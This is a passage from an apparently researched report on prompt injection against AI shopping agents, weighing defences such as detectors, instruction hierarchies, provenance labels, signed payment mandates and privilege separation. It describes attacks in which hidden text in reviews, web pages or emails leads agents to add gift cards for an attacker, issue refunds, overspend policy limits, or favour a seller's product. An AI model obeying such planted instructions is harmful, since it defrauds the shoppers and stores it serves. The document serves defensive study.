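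Reports can also overstate the harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the campaigns Zscaler described caused agents to make unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses". Zscaler reports no such losses. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and it seems to present payments made in a test as payments by victims. Anyone counting incidents from this database would wrongly include a confirmed loss. Security companies also have a commercial reason to stress the danger, since Unit 42 and Zscaler both advertise protection against it in their reports.

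Successful attacks may in fact be rare. Outside agents may still handle little shopping, many purchases need the shopper's approval, and a criminal who wants card numbers can set up a fake shop for human visitors without having to predict how a model will respond. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more useful targets and AI makes the attacks cheaper.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence of confirmed cases proves. Suppose each successful attack has a probability $d$ of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance of hearing about none of $N$ attacks is then:

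$$(1-d)^N$$

If one attack in ten became public, the chance of seeing no reports would fall to 5% after about 28 attacks, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that very few had succeeded. If one in a thousand did, it would take about 3,000 attacks for the chance to fall to 5%. Nobody has measured this fraction, $d$, for shopping agents. It might be fairly high for attacks that steal card details, because banks and customers look for fraud, but it is probably close to zero for a review that makes an agent choose the wrong kettle.

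## Can planted text be filtered out or ignored?

A company can try to stop planted text without redesigning its agent. It can clean a record's fields, screen them with a program that flags attacks, or use a model trained to put its user's instructions above anything it retrieves. Suppose an attacker posts three reviews of the Tarn kettle. One tells AI assistants to buy the Fell, a second imitates a store record that gives the Fell a rating of 4.9, and a third contains an invented story about the Tarn scalding a child. Each defence handles these reviews differently.

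### Cleaning the fields

Field cleaning, or sanitisation, removes or rejects text based on its form, such as its length, characters or any code in it, and ignores its meaning. A store can clean text when somebody submits it, which protects every agent that later reads the field but leaves older entries unchanged. An agent operator can instead clean text as the agent reads it, which also covers older entries, but each operator must do this separately.

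Cleaning works best on fields with few legitimate values. A stock field that accepts only five values can reject any planted sentence, but a review or complaint form has to accept almost any text. In ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's web form, the planted text contained a request in ordinary English for the leads' email addresses and a line of web-page code for an image that would send them out (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Stripping code from the form would have removed that line and probably broken this version of the attack. The request for the addresses would have remained, and the attacker could have tried describing the image in words.

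Cleaning would therefore miss the order to buy the Fell and the scalding story, since both are ordinary sentences. It could damage the forged rating by removing the braces and quotation marks that make it look like a record. But Choi and colleagues found that models also accept badly formed records, so some forgeries would still work. Cleaning would also damage text from honest customers, who use quotation marks for inches and sometimes paste in error messages.

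Web-page tests by Khodayari and colleagues suggested that an attack can become more convincing if a filter removes the code that hides a passage but keeps the words. Deleting all hidden text avoids this, but it also removes the image descriptions that blind shoppers rely on.

### Detectors and the base rate

A detector is a small classifier, a program trained on examples to tell attacks from legitimate text. It scores each piece of incoming text, and if the score passes a threshold, the agent's software drops the text or stops and asks a person. Detectors are popular because they require no change to the agent or its model.

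The main difficulty in detecting planted text is that it is rare. Suppose a store has 100,000 reviews, one of them planted, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews. Even if the detector is certain to catch the planted review, it will also flag about 1,000 honest ones. At a minute each, an employee would need about 17 hours to check them all.

More generally, let $b$ be the share of reviews that are planted, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $t$ the share of planted reviews that the detector catches. The number of honest reviews flagged for each true hit is:

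$$\frac{f(1-b)}{t\,b}$$

A detector that catches half the planted reviews has $t = 0.5$, so the store gets 2,000 false alarms for each planted review it catches. Even a detector that catches every planted review would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 to reduce that to one false alarm per catch.

The store might skip the human check and just keep flagged reviews away from its agent. Losing 1% of reviews would do little harm if the losses were random, but they probably wouldn't be. Detectors are most likely to flag honest reviews that sound like orders, such as "ignore the bad reviews and buy this kettle". *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on honest text meant to trigger false alarms, and argues that the usual single score hides the harm these errors do. The loss also grows if the software drops a whole page over one flagged review. With 50 honest reviews on a page and independent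 errors, the agent would lose about 39% of pages.

### The October 2026 re-evaluation

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Agent benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu replayed these calls without a language model, which produced tool replies known to contain no attacks. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls, and labelled every reply that changed as poisoned.

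One test used the τ-bench records with attack instructions planted in the product names, which marketplace sellers write. The instructions came from another benchmark, InjecAgent, which has 62 of them. The detectors had to separate the 584 poisoned replies from 1,533 clean ones. Liu also used AgentDojo's simulated tasks and BIPIA, a benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows seven of the detectors.

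| Detector | Honest τ-bench replies flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked | Poisoned product names caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| Sheltron | 4.4% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 20.1% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
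| PIGuard | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 67.7% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. For the other three, Liu adjusted the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the honest text in that benchmark. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its honest replies, so the share of blocked tasks is higher than the share of flagged replies.

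The best detectors did well on the product names. But PIGuard, which an operator might have chosen for its BIPIA score, missed almost every AgentDojo attack. It also raised false alarms on harmless text. For example, it gave the highest possible attack score to a simulated bank's reply that said only that it had updated a password.

Liu compared the detectors' rankings on different benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings by attacks caught, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For rankings by false alarms, τ between the agent benchmarks was 0.67. False-alarm rates are therefore easier to predict than catch rates, at least for similar kinds of data.

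None of these tests is large enough to settle the base-rate problem. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 honest replies, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2% would do the same about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would flag about 200 honest reviews at the store with 100,000 reviews. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 honest reviews without a false alarm.

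The catch rates are also optimistic. Liu set each threshold on the same honest text used for the test, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. No attacker rewrote the attacks to get past a particular detector. Liu also put the attack in the product name, and different detectors might work better on attacks in reviews.

### Why a high score may not carry over

PIGuard's results are largely explained by its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA samples, some with attacks and some without. From these, PIGuard learned to recognise attacks in the kinds of email and table that BIPIA uses. The 95.1% in the table counts only BIPIA attacks that weren't in the training data, but these were produced in the same way as the half of BIPIA's attacks that the training data drew on, and placed in the same kinds of email and table. Including that half therefore raised the figure only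 to 97.9%.

It had also seen 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside a tool's reply. In the product-name test, it caught 52.1% of poisoned replies with attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't, so having seen an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. By contrast, Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources checked for Horizon-Labs, but these sources contained documents and tool replies with planted instructions, much like the text in the agent tests.

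Testing a detector on examples held back from its training data does not reveal this problem. *PIDS-Bench* reports that most evaluations test detectors this way, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that this can greatly inflate results. A store would learn more by planting test attacks in copies of its own records.

Reformatting the data helps a little. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. But with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

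Detectors look for instructions, so even the best ones are unlikely to flag the forged rating or the scalding story. Liu also asked a general-purpose model whether a tool's reply was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. One model used this way caught 78.3% of the poisoned product names. But a shopper who asks for a well-reviewed kettle wants the agent to use ratings, so a forged 4.9 would probably pass this test.

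OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters usually miss well-developed attacks. Its example, an email about a company restructuring, asked for an employee's details and stated that the assistant had full authorisation to process them. The email worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says that catching such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

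### Training a model to rank its orders

The third defence is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources a model may obey. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and then any in text that a tool returns. A label on each piece of text shows the model where it came from. Wallace and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 and trained models on examples of conflicting instructions, which made them more resistant to attack. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that the method requires access to the model's internals, so a store that rents a model can't apply it.

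Developers now generate the training attacks automatically. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that trained against a group of defender models. Training rewarded the attacker for causing a real failure, such as getting a defender to follow an instruction planted in a web page or email. It rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and still completing their original task, so they gained nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. On one set of scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers found one in 13%.

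OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks still succeeded 3.77% of the time against that model's largest version, Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an equivalent rate of 0.21% for the next model, Astra. Both rates come from OpenAI's own tests, against attackers related to the one used in training. In an outside test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol.

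Training a model to ignore planted instructions loses little honest content if it works as intended, because the model still reads the rest of the review. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and found that its normal abilities were unaffected. The training may harm sellers in a less obvious way, though. In Paeng's earbud experiment, resistant models ranked a brand lower after someone had planted an instruction in a document about it.

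A good score can also overstate what the model has learned. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that recognises a planted order as illegitimate from one that ignores the order because it is irrelevant to the task. A shopping agent might ignore an order to change a file's permissions only because it has nothing to do with shopping. That agent could still be misled by a false stock notice recommending the Fell, which is relevant to its task.

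Attackers can also exploit the ranking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) studies planted text made to look like a message from a higher-ranking source, so that a model following the hierarchy ends up obeying the attacker. For example, a review could contain an instruction laid out like a new message from the shopper.

The hierarchy ranks instructions but doesn't cover which factual claims a model should accept. Training may even make models too trusting of tool output. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found cases in which the ranking inverted, and suggests this happens because tools are usually right during training. A search result or a calculation is often more accurate than the user. A model trained this way has no obvious reason to doubt a rating of 4.9 or a report of a scalded child.

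### Is a small failure rate good enough?

Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. He was answering an article in *The Economist* that compared AI developers to Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built bridges much stronger than necessary. He doesn't think this approach works against an attacker. Bad iron fails by chance, but an attacker who knows that 1% of attacks get through will look for one that does.

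In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives figures that show the effect of retries. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. Anthropic also tested the models with probes, which inspect a tool's reply for planted instructions before the model acts on it. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning turned on:

| Attacker | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
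|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Off | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |
| Earlier version | On | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Stronger version | Off | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger version | On | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The earlier attacker succeeded in about one of every 330 attempts, but by trying repeatedly it succeeded at least once in more than a sixth of the scenarios. The probes cut its successful attempts by 70% but fully protected only two more scenarios. With Claude Opus 5, the probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

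Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios, while a real one usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with every attempt. That is a fair point about a company's private programming agent, but a weaker one about shopping agents, because an attacker can often practise on the same model in private. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

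Developers don't promise to stop every attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The company aims to make attacks steadily harder to carry out. In one case, its automated attacker planted an email that made the browser agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks found this way and released that version to all Atlas users.

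Reducing the share of agents that are fooled can end petty cheating while leaving the most harmful attacks profitable. On the earlier figures for the Fell, a seller pays $20 for a fake review and earns $18 on each extra kettle. Suppose 10,000 agents read the review. If it fools one in a thousand, the seller sells ten extra kettles and makes $160 after paying for the review. If it fools one in ten thousand, the seller sells only one extra kettle and loses $2. At that lower rate, a thief who pays the same $20 and makes $500 from each victim still comes out $480 ahead.

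Layers of defence can lower the rate further. Anthropic combines its probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past a check on what the model reads and another on what it does. Across 110 browser scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten without these defences and in none with both in place. If each check missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would pass both. But a review that steers the agent to the Fell could easily defeat both at once, because the shopper asked the agent to buy a kettle.

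Limits on what an agent can do work even when the attack goes unrecognised. OpenAI compares a support agent to a human employee who hands out refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the employee, so ordinary software caps the amount. In the DTap test by Chen and colleagues, an agent granted $325 in store credit because of a forged manager's note, although company policy allowed only $100. Had the payment software enforced that policy, the note could have cost the store no more than $100.

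## What can records of origin prove?

A refund cap limits the loss from a forged manager's note, but a record showing that no manager wrote the note could have stopped the agent from relying on it. Such a record, called provenance, shows who wrote a piece of data, when, and through which channel, such as a seller account or a web form. An operator that uses provenance doesn't have to decide whether a text looks like an attack, a judgement that detectors often get wrong.

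### Labels on the kettle record

Suppose a store labelled each part of the Tarn kettle's record, along with the shopper's own details. The labels might look like this, with invented dates:

| Item | Writer | Channel | Time | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product ID, kettle_017 | Store | Catalogue software | 3 March | Put the kettle in the cart |
| Description | Tarn Home | Seller account | 3 March | Compare features, as the seller's own claims |
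| Price, $34.99 | Tarn Home | Seller account | Today, 09:10 | Check the $40 limit |
| Rating, 4.6 from 212 customers | Store, from customers' ratings | Rating software | Today, 06:00 | Decide whether the kettle is well reviewed |
| Review | A customer who bought the kettle | Review form | 20 November | Weigh it as one customer's opinion |
| Delivery address | The shopper | Account settings | 14 May | Fill in the checkout |

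The store's software would write these labels from what it already knows, such as which account was logged in, and nobody who supplies the text could edit them. The agent's operator could then set rules:

- A delivery address may come only from the shopper's account or the shopper's own message. No review may supply one.
- A product ID may come only from the store's catalogue.
- A rating counts as a rating only if the store calculated it.
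- A refund approval counts only if it came from a manager's account.

These rules would stop only some planted reviews. A review that imitates a store record with a rating of 4.9 still has a customer's label on every word, so the software would reject the 4.9. A review that tells the agent to buy the Fell is harder to stop, because reviews are supposed to affect which kettle the agent prefers, and the rules can't distinguish an agent that obeyed a review from one that found it persuasive. The invented story about a scalded child also passes, and its label is correct, because a customer account did post it.

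UCP's sample product record has no labels of this kind, but the protocol has a rule about the origin of checkout data. In the August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the "signals" field may hold only what the shopper's platform has observed itself or can verify through a third party, never the buyer's own claims. A separate "context" field holds provisional information, which the store may ignore if it conflicts with something more reliable. This rule protects stores from false claims about buyers but doesn't address false claims in reviews.

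### Copies and summaries

A label helps only if it is still attached when the agent decides. Software that copies text should copy the label too, and the label should keep the original writer's name. If an order stores the Tarn's title from the day of purchase, the title should still count as Tarn Home's text, even though the store owns the order. Search systems often split long pages into passages before indexing them, so each passage needs its own copy of the label.

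Summaries are more difficult because they mix writers. A cautious rule permits a summary only those uses that all its sources permit. If $U(x_i)$ is the set of permitted uses for source $x_i$, then for a summary $s$ of $n$ sources:

$$U(s) = U(x_1) \cap U(x_2) \cap \dots \cap U(x_n)$$

For example, an AI system might summarize the Tarn's rating, description and forty reviews in one paragraph. The agent is allowed to use the store's rating to decide whether the kettle is well reviewed, but not an individual review. It therefore can't use the paragraph, which draws partly on reviews, and must check the rating field instead. Under the same rule, an AI-written case note that condenses a customer's complaint would not count as the company's own finding.

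After enough summarising, nearly everything ends up with the most restrictive label, which security engineers call label creep. A company could avoid this by asking the model to name a source for each sentence it writes, but the model can name the wrong source, and an attacker could plant text to make it do so. Ordinary software can record exactly which texts went into the model, though not which of them influenced a particular sentence.

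The model shouldn't check the labels, either. If store data enters the context under a line of plain text such as "source: store", a reviewer can type the same line in a review. Models accept such imitations fairly often, as Choi and colleagues found with forged records. The rules need to run in ordinary software that keeps its own copy of the labels, which requires a different agent design.

### Badges, identity checks and signed files

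Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge is a widely used origin label. It shows that the reviewer's account bought the product but not who ultimately paid, so a fake review can still get the badge if its writer receives a private refund.

The badge does make sabotage more expensive. In the travel experiment by Zendel and colleagues, four planted reviews were enough for most attacks to succeed. If agents ignored danger reports without a badge, the Fell's seller would have to buy four Tarn kettles to plant that many, which would cost about $140 unless the store took them back. But agents would also ignore a genuine warning from someone who received the kettle as a gift.

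In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces since 2023 to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers. This helps a store or a regulator find whoever planted a false description, but a verified seller can still lie about boiling times. And if a thief takes over Tarn Home's account, the thief's text will have Tarn Home's label. The time and channel of a change may then be more useful than the name on it. If the company normally updates its listings through a feed, a store could hold back a change that arrives at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar computer.

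A merchant could also sign its product feed. Its software would use the file and a secret key to compute a signature, and anyone with the matching public key could then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. An agent could therefore detect a description that was altered after it left the merchant, but the merchant could still sign a false rating. UCP supports signatures on individual requests, which the receiver checks on arrival. A description that passes through several companies would need a lasting signature, which the mandates extension provides only for checkouts.

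Content credentials do something similar for images. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the picture. Some cameras and programs already do this, but many genuine photographs still lack a record, so a missing one is weak evidence of fraud. The record is also easily lost. An agent that looks at a screenshot receives only the pixels, so content credentials would not have helped it detect that Zhang and colleagues had inserted a candy watch into a picture of Amazon's search results.

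### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures later, once the agent has filled a cart. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, handles a purchase with the shopper present as follows:

1. The store sends the agent a signed checkout with the items and prices.
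2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the purchase to the shopper and obtains a signature.
4. The company that holds the shopper's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a means of payment.
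5. The store confirms that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it created, has the payment processed and returns a receipt.

UCP allows the signature in step 3 to come from either the shopper or the company running the shopping platform, which signs with its own key after the shopper consents. If the company signs, the store has to trust its claim that the shopper consented.

A shopper can also approve limits in advance, such as one kettle for at most $40, and let the agent buy later. The agent signs the final mandates with its own key, and the store and payment companies check them against the limits.

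AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If planted text leads an agent to a bad product, the protocol relies on the shopper's limits to contain the loss. A $40 limit would block a $400 kettle but not the Fell at $38.

Repeat orders are a weak point in AP2's design. An agent must not reuse an advance approval until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But AP2 relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates, though AP2 doesn't require them to.

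### A valid signature on a corrupted cart

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a hypothetical theft in which planted text corrupts a shopper's cart before the shopper approves it. The researchers used language models to help create the scenario and did not report testing it.

An attacker sets up a website of discount codes. When a shopping agent visits it during a purchase, hidden text leads the agent to add a $100 digital gift card, addressed to the attacker, to the cart. The badly designed approval screen shows only the total, and the agent may attribute the increase to tax and fees. The shopper approves the purchase, and the attacker receives the gift card.

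If the shopper was buying the Tarn, the store's signature proves that the store offered a kettle and a gift card for $134.99 in total. The shopper's signature proves that someone with access to the shopper's key approved this cart, and the matching hashes prove that nobody changed it afterwards. But the agent added the gift card before anyone signed, and the signatures can't show why the agent added it or whether the shopper saw or wanted it.

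This could matter in a dispute, because AP2 describes the mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. But a signature on a full list of items doesn't prove that the screen displayed the full list. A screen that hid the gift card would violate the specification, which requires informed consent, but a shopper who complained would still have to explain a valid signature on a cart that contained the gift card. Unit 42 expects the retailer to suffer too, through the reversed payment and damage to its reputation.

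A limit set in advance would help if it were specific enough. A $40 cap would block the $134.99 cart, but a $5 gift card would bring the total to $39.99 and might pass unless the shopper had also limited which items the agent could buy.

In a second scenario from Unit 42, hidden text in a product listing contains instructions for agents to issue refunds immediately, without checking that the returned item is on its way back. An origin label would help more than a signature here, because a store could refuse to let text from a seller change its refund procedure.

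In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether mandates protect a product choice. They built an AP2 shopping system on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. An instruction planted in one product's description put that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's stated preferences. All the mandates remained valid. The test was small, with one model and one request, and it used an earlier version of the protocol. A true success rate of 74% would produce ten successes out of ten about one time in twenty. But the result doesn't depend on a flaw in the signatures, because the attack ended before the shopper signed anything.

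AP2 is a published specification that companies can use, but the industry hasn't yet agreed on a standard. According to AP2, merchants that use UCP can add the protocol as an option if they want agents to buy when the shopper is absent. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 as a starting point that its payments group will evaluate and develop further. In September the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish such standards.

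Card companies are working on a related scheme through EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for chip cards. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the scheme would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. EMVCo has released the scheme only as a draft for comment.

### Detecting linked reviewers

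Labels can also help an agent or a store decide how much weight to give a claim. Fifty reviews from fifty independent customers are much better evidence than fifty reviews from one seller's helpers, even if the words are identical.

Review sites learned long ago that they couldn't identify fake reviews from the text alone. Zendel and colleagues describe how researchers turned to the behaviour of the accounts instead. In a 2013 study of Yelp, account behaviour predicted which reviews the site had filtered out much better than the language of the reviews did. The study measured agreement with Yelp's filter, which may have been wrong. Later systems connect reviews that share an author or a product, and look for groups of accounts that reviewed the same items within a short period.

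Coincidences of this kind should be rare among unconnected customers. If two accounts each reviewed ten products chosen at random from 100,000, the chance that they had any product in common would be about 0.1%. Real customers don't choose at random, and thousands of them may review the same popular phone in the week it comes out. It is more suspicious when two accounts review the same four obscure kitchen gadgets within three days. A seller can make the pattern harder to see by recruiting genuine shoppers with varied histories and spreading their reviews over several months.

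The store has the information needed for this analysis, while an outside agent usually sees only a username, a date and the text. Zendel and colleagues suggest that platforms could give agents evidence from account histories and networks of reviewers, though a store might hesitate to reveal how it catches fake accounts.

### Asking for corroboration

An agent can do a rougher version of this check using what is on the page. Zendel and colleagues added a rule to the agent's system prompt. If a review reported a danger, the agent had to treat the report as unverified when only a small minority of sources made it or when the accounts behind it were very similar in wording, timing or structure. The agent could mention an unverified danger but had to find independent support before ruling out a provider.

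They tested the instruction on three models, with 450 answers in all. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the planted danger in 98.4% of their answers, but they ruled out an honest provider in 4.0%, down from 90.9%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained the most vulnerable, at 8.7%, while the other two models chose the attacker's company no more than 1.3% of the time.

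The attacker in this test did not adapt to the new instruction. A real attacker could use more accounts, vary the wording and spread the story over several sites. In the search experiment by Chen and colleagues, attacks were more successful when planted pages from different kinds of source agreed, so a better-funded attacker may be able to supply the agreement that a corroboration rule requires. The rule also delays honest warnings. If the Tarn's lid really is dangerous, the first customer to report it will have no corroboration. The shopper would probably still hear about the report, since the agents kept mentioning dangers that they no longer acted on.

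### Merging repeated claims

ANTIDOTE, the system by Hou and colleagues, reduces the value of repetition without trying to identify who wrote the reviews. One part searches for a wider range of products, and another, called Sieve, processes the reviews before the agent ranks anything.

Sieve uses a language model to extract claims about specific features of the product, its delivery or the service. From "the lid stays cool, but delivery took two weeks", it would take a positive claim about the lid and a negative one about delivery. From "best purchase ever!" it should take nothing. The model then groups claims that mean the same thing, and the system records only whether each group is empty:

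$$x_{a,d,s} = \max_{e \in E} \mathbb{1}\big[\psi(e) = (a,d,s)\big]$$

Here $E$ contains all the claims from a product's reviews, and $\psi$ assigns each claim $e$ to a feature $a$, an aspect $d$ of that feature, and a sign $s$, positive or negative. The bracket equals 1 if a claim belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum is therefore 1 whether one customer or two hundred praise the lid.

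The researchers compared Sieve with a warning in the model's prompt and with two defences designed for GEO attacks. They used the attack with invented claims about the last-placed product's features. The table shows how many places the product rose, so lower numbers are better.

| Defence | GPT-5.5, claims in 20% of reviews | GPT-5.5, in all reviews | Qwen3.5, in 20% | Qwen3.5, in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
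| None | 13 | 40 | 18 | 44 |
| Warning in the prompt | 12 | 37 | 16 | 39 |
| SCI-Defense | 13 | 32 | 14 | 35 |
| SafeGEO | 10 | 30 | 13 | 30 |
| Sieve | 10 | 14 | 12 | 16 |

Sieve removed nearly all the benefit the attacker got from the extra reviews but did much less against the smaller attack. On GPT-5.5, an attacker who reached a fifth of the reviews still gained 10 places, compared with 13 without Sieve. Sieve doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a new lie counts in full the first time it appears.

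When every review contained empty praise, the full system limited the product's rise to two places on both models. Without the merging step, the product rose 13 places on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Qwen3.5. The extraction step should already have removed praise that contained no claim, so perhaps the extractor sometimes turns enthusiasm into a claim about quality.

The processing didn't make ordinary recommendations worse. With GPT-5.5 on products from Taobao, Sieve alone raised the share of suitable products in the top ten from 56.0% to 57.1%, as judged by another AI model. Sieve also increased the amount of text the models processed from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the time taken from 20 to 23 seconds. A store could reduce the delay by preparing the claims in advance. The researchers did not test ANTIDOTE in a working store.

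Ignoring repetition also discards honest information. A leak reported by two hundred customers looks the same to the agent as a leak reported by one. This could make sabotage easier. If two hundred buyers write that the Tarn's lid is safe and the Fell's seller plants one review saying the lid scalds people, Sieve records one positive and one negative claim about the lid. The main tests measured how far an attacker could promote a product, so they don't show how well the system handles an attack on a rival.

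## Can an agent be built so that data cannot give it orders?

A rule about who may supply a delivery address works only if software applies it before the agent acts. In the usual agent loop, one model both reads the reviews and decides what to click, so software has no chance to apply the rule in between. Privilege separation creates that chance by preventing the part of the agent that reads untrusted text from choosing or taking consequential actions. The idea comes from operating systems, where programmers split a program so that an attacker who took over the exposed part would not control the rest.

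Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, and recommend building narrower ones. In their simplest design, which suits a support bot, the bot matches the customer's message to one of a few actions, such as sending a link to the last order, and never reads the result. Text planted in the order record therefore can't affect the bot, but the bot also can't answer questions about the order.

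### A planner and a reader

In 2023, Willison proposed a more capable design that uses two models. One, the planner, receives the shopper's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The other, the reader, reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answer under a name such as SUMMARY_1. The planner can then have the software show SUMMARY_1 to the shopper without reading its contents.

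This is enough for a shopper who wants a summary of the Tarn kettle's reviews. A planted order to buy the Fell may end up in the summary, but the reader can't buy anything. The design doesn't work for a shopper who wants the agent to choose, because the planner can't compare kettles using summaries it can't read.

The separation also has to hold between agents. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker plants text in a database, and the text reaches an agent that handles email. If that agent's planner reads the text directly, the text can make the planner send private information to the attacker. A shopper's agent would also have to treat messages from a store's agent as untrusted.

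### A plan fixed before reading

Another approach is to have the agent write down all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. For the kettle, the plan might be:

1. Search the store for kettles under $40.
2. Have the reader pick the best-reviewed one.
3. Put that kettle in the cart.
4. Ask the shopper to approve the purchase.

A planted review can't add a step that posts the shopper's address online, but it can still change which kettle goes into the cart, because the plan leaves that choice to the part of the agent that reads the reviews. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, who is specified in the plan, but it can change what the message says.

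Security researchers say this protects the control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) but not the data flow (which values those actions use). A fixed plan is also useless when the user wants the agent to follow instructions found in data, for example by carrying out every request in their email.

### Numbers instead of text

The planner could choose between kettles if the reader passed it information about the reviews in a form that can't contain an order. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* proposes four such forms: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no answers, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The developer also has to limit how many values the reader may return, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

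For shopping, the reader takes one review at a time and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Ordinary software then gives the planner the median of each score and the number of reviews.

Suppose the Tarn has five honest reviews with support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, giving a median of 8. If the Fell's seller adds a hostile review that makes the reader return 0, the median is still 8, although the average falls from 8.2 to 6.8. As long as most reviews are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. A new product is easier to damage. If a kettle has only two honest reviews, three planted ones can bring its median down to 0.

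| What the planted review contains | What it can do |
|---|---|
| An order to buy the Fell | At worst, give this review false scores |
| A new delivery address | Nothing beyond its scores, because the reader can't pass on an address |
| A forged "Read More" button | Nothing beyond its scores, because the planner never sees the text |
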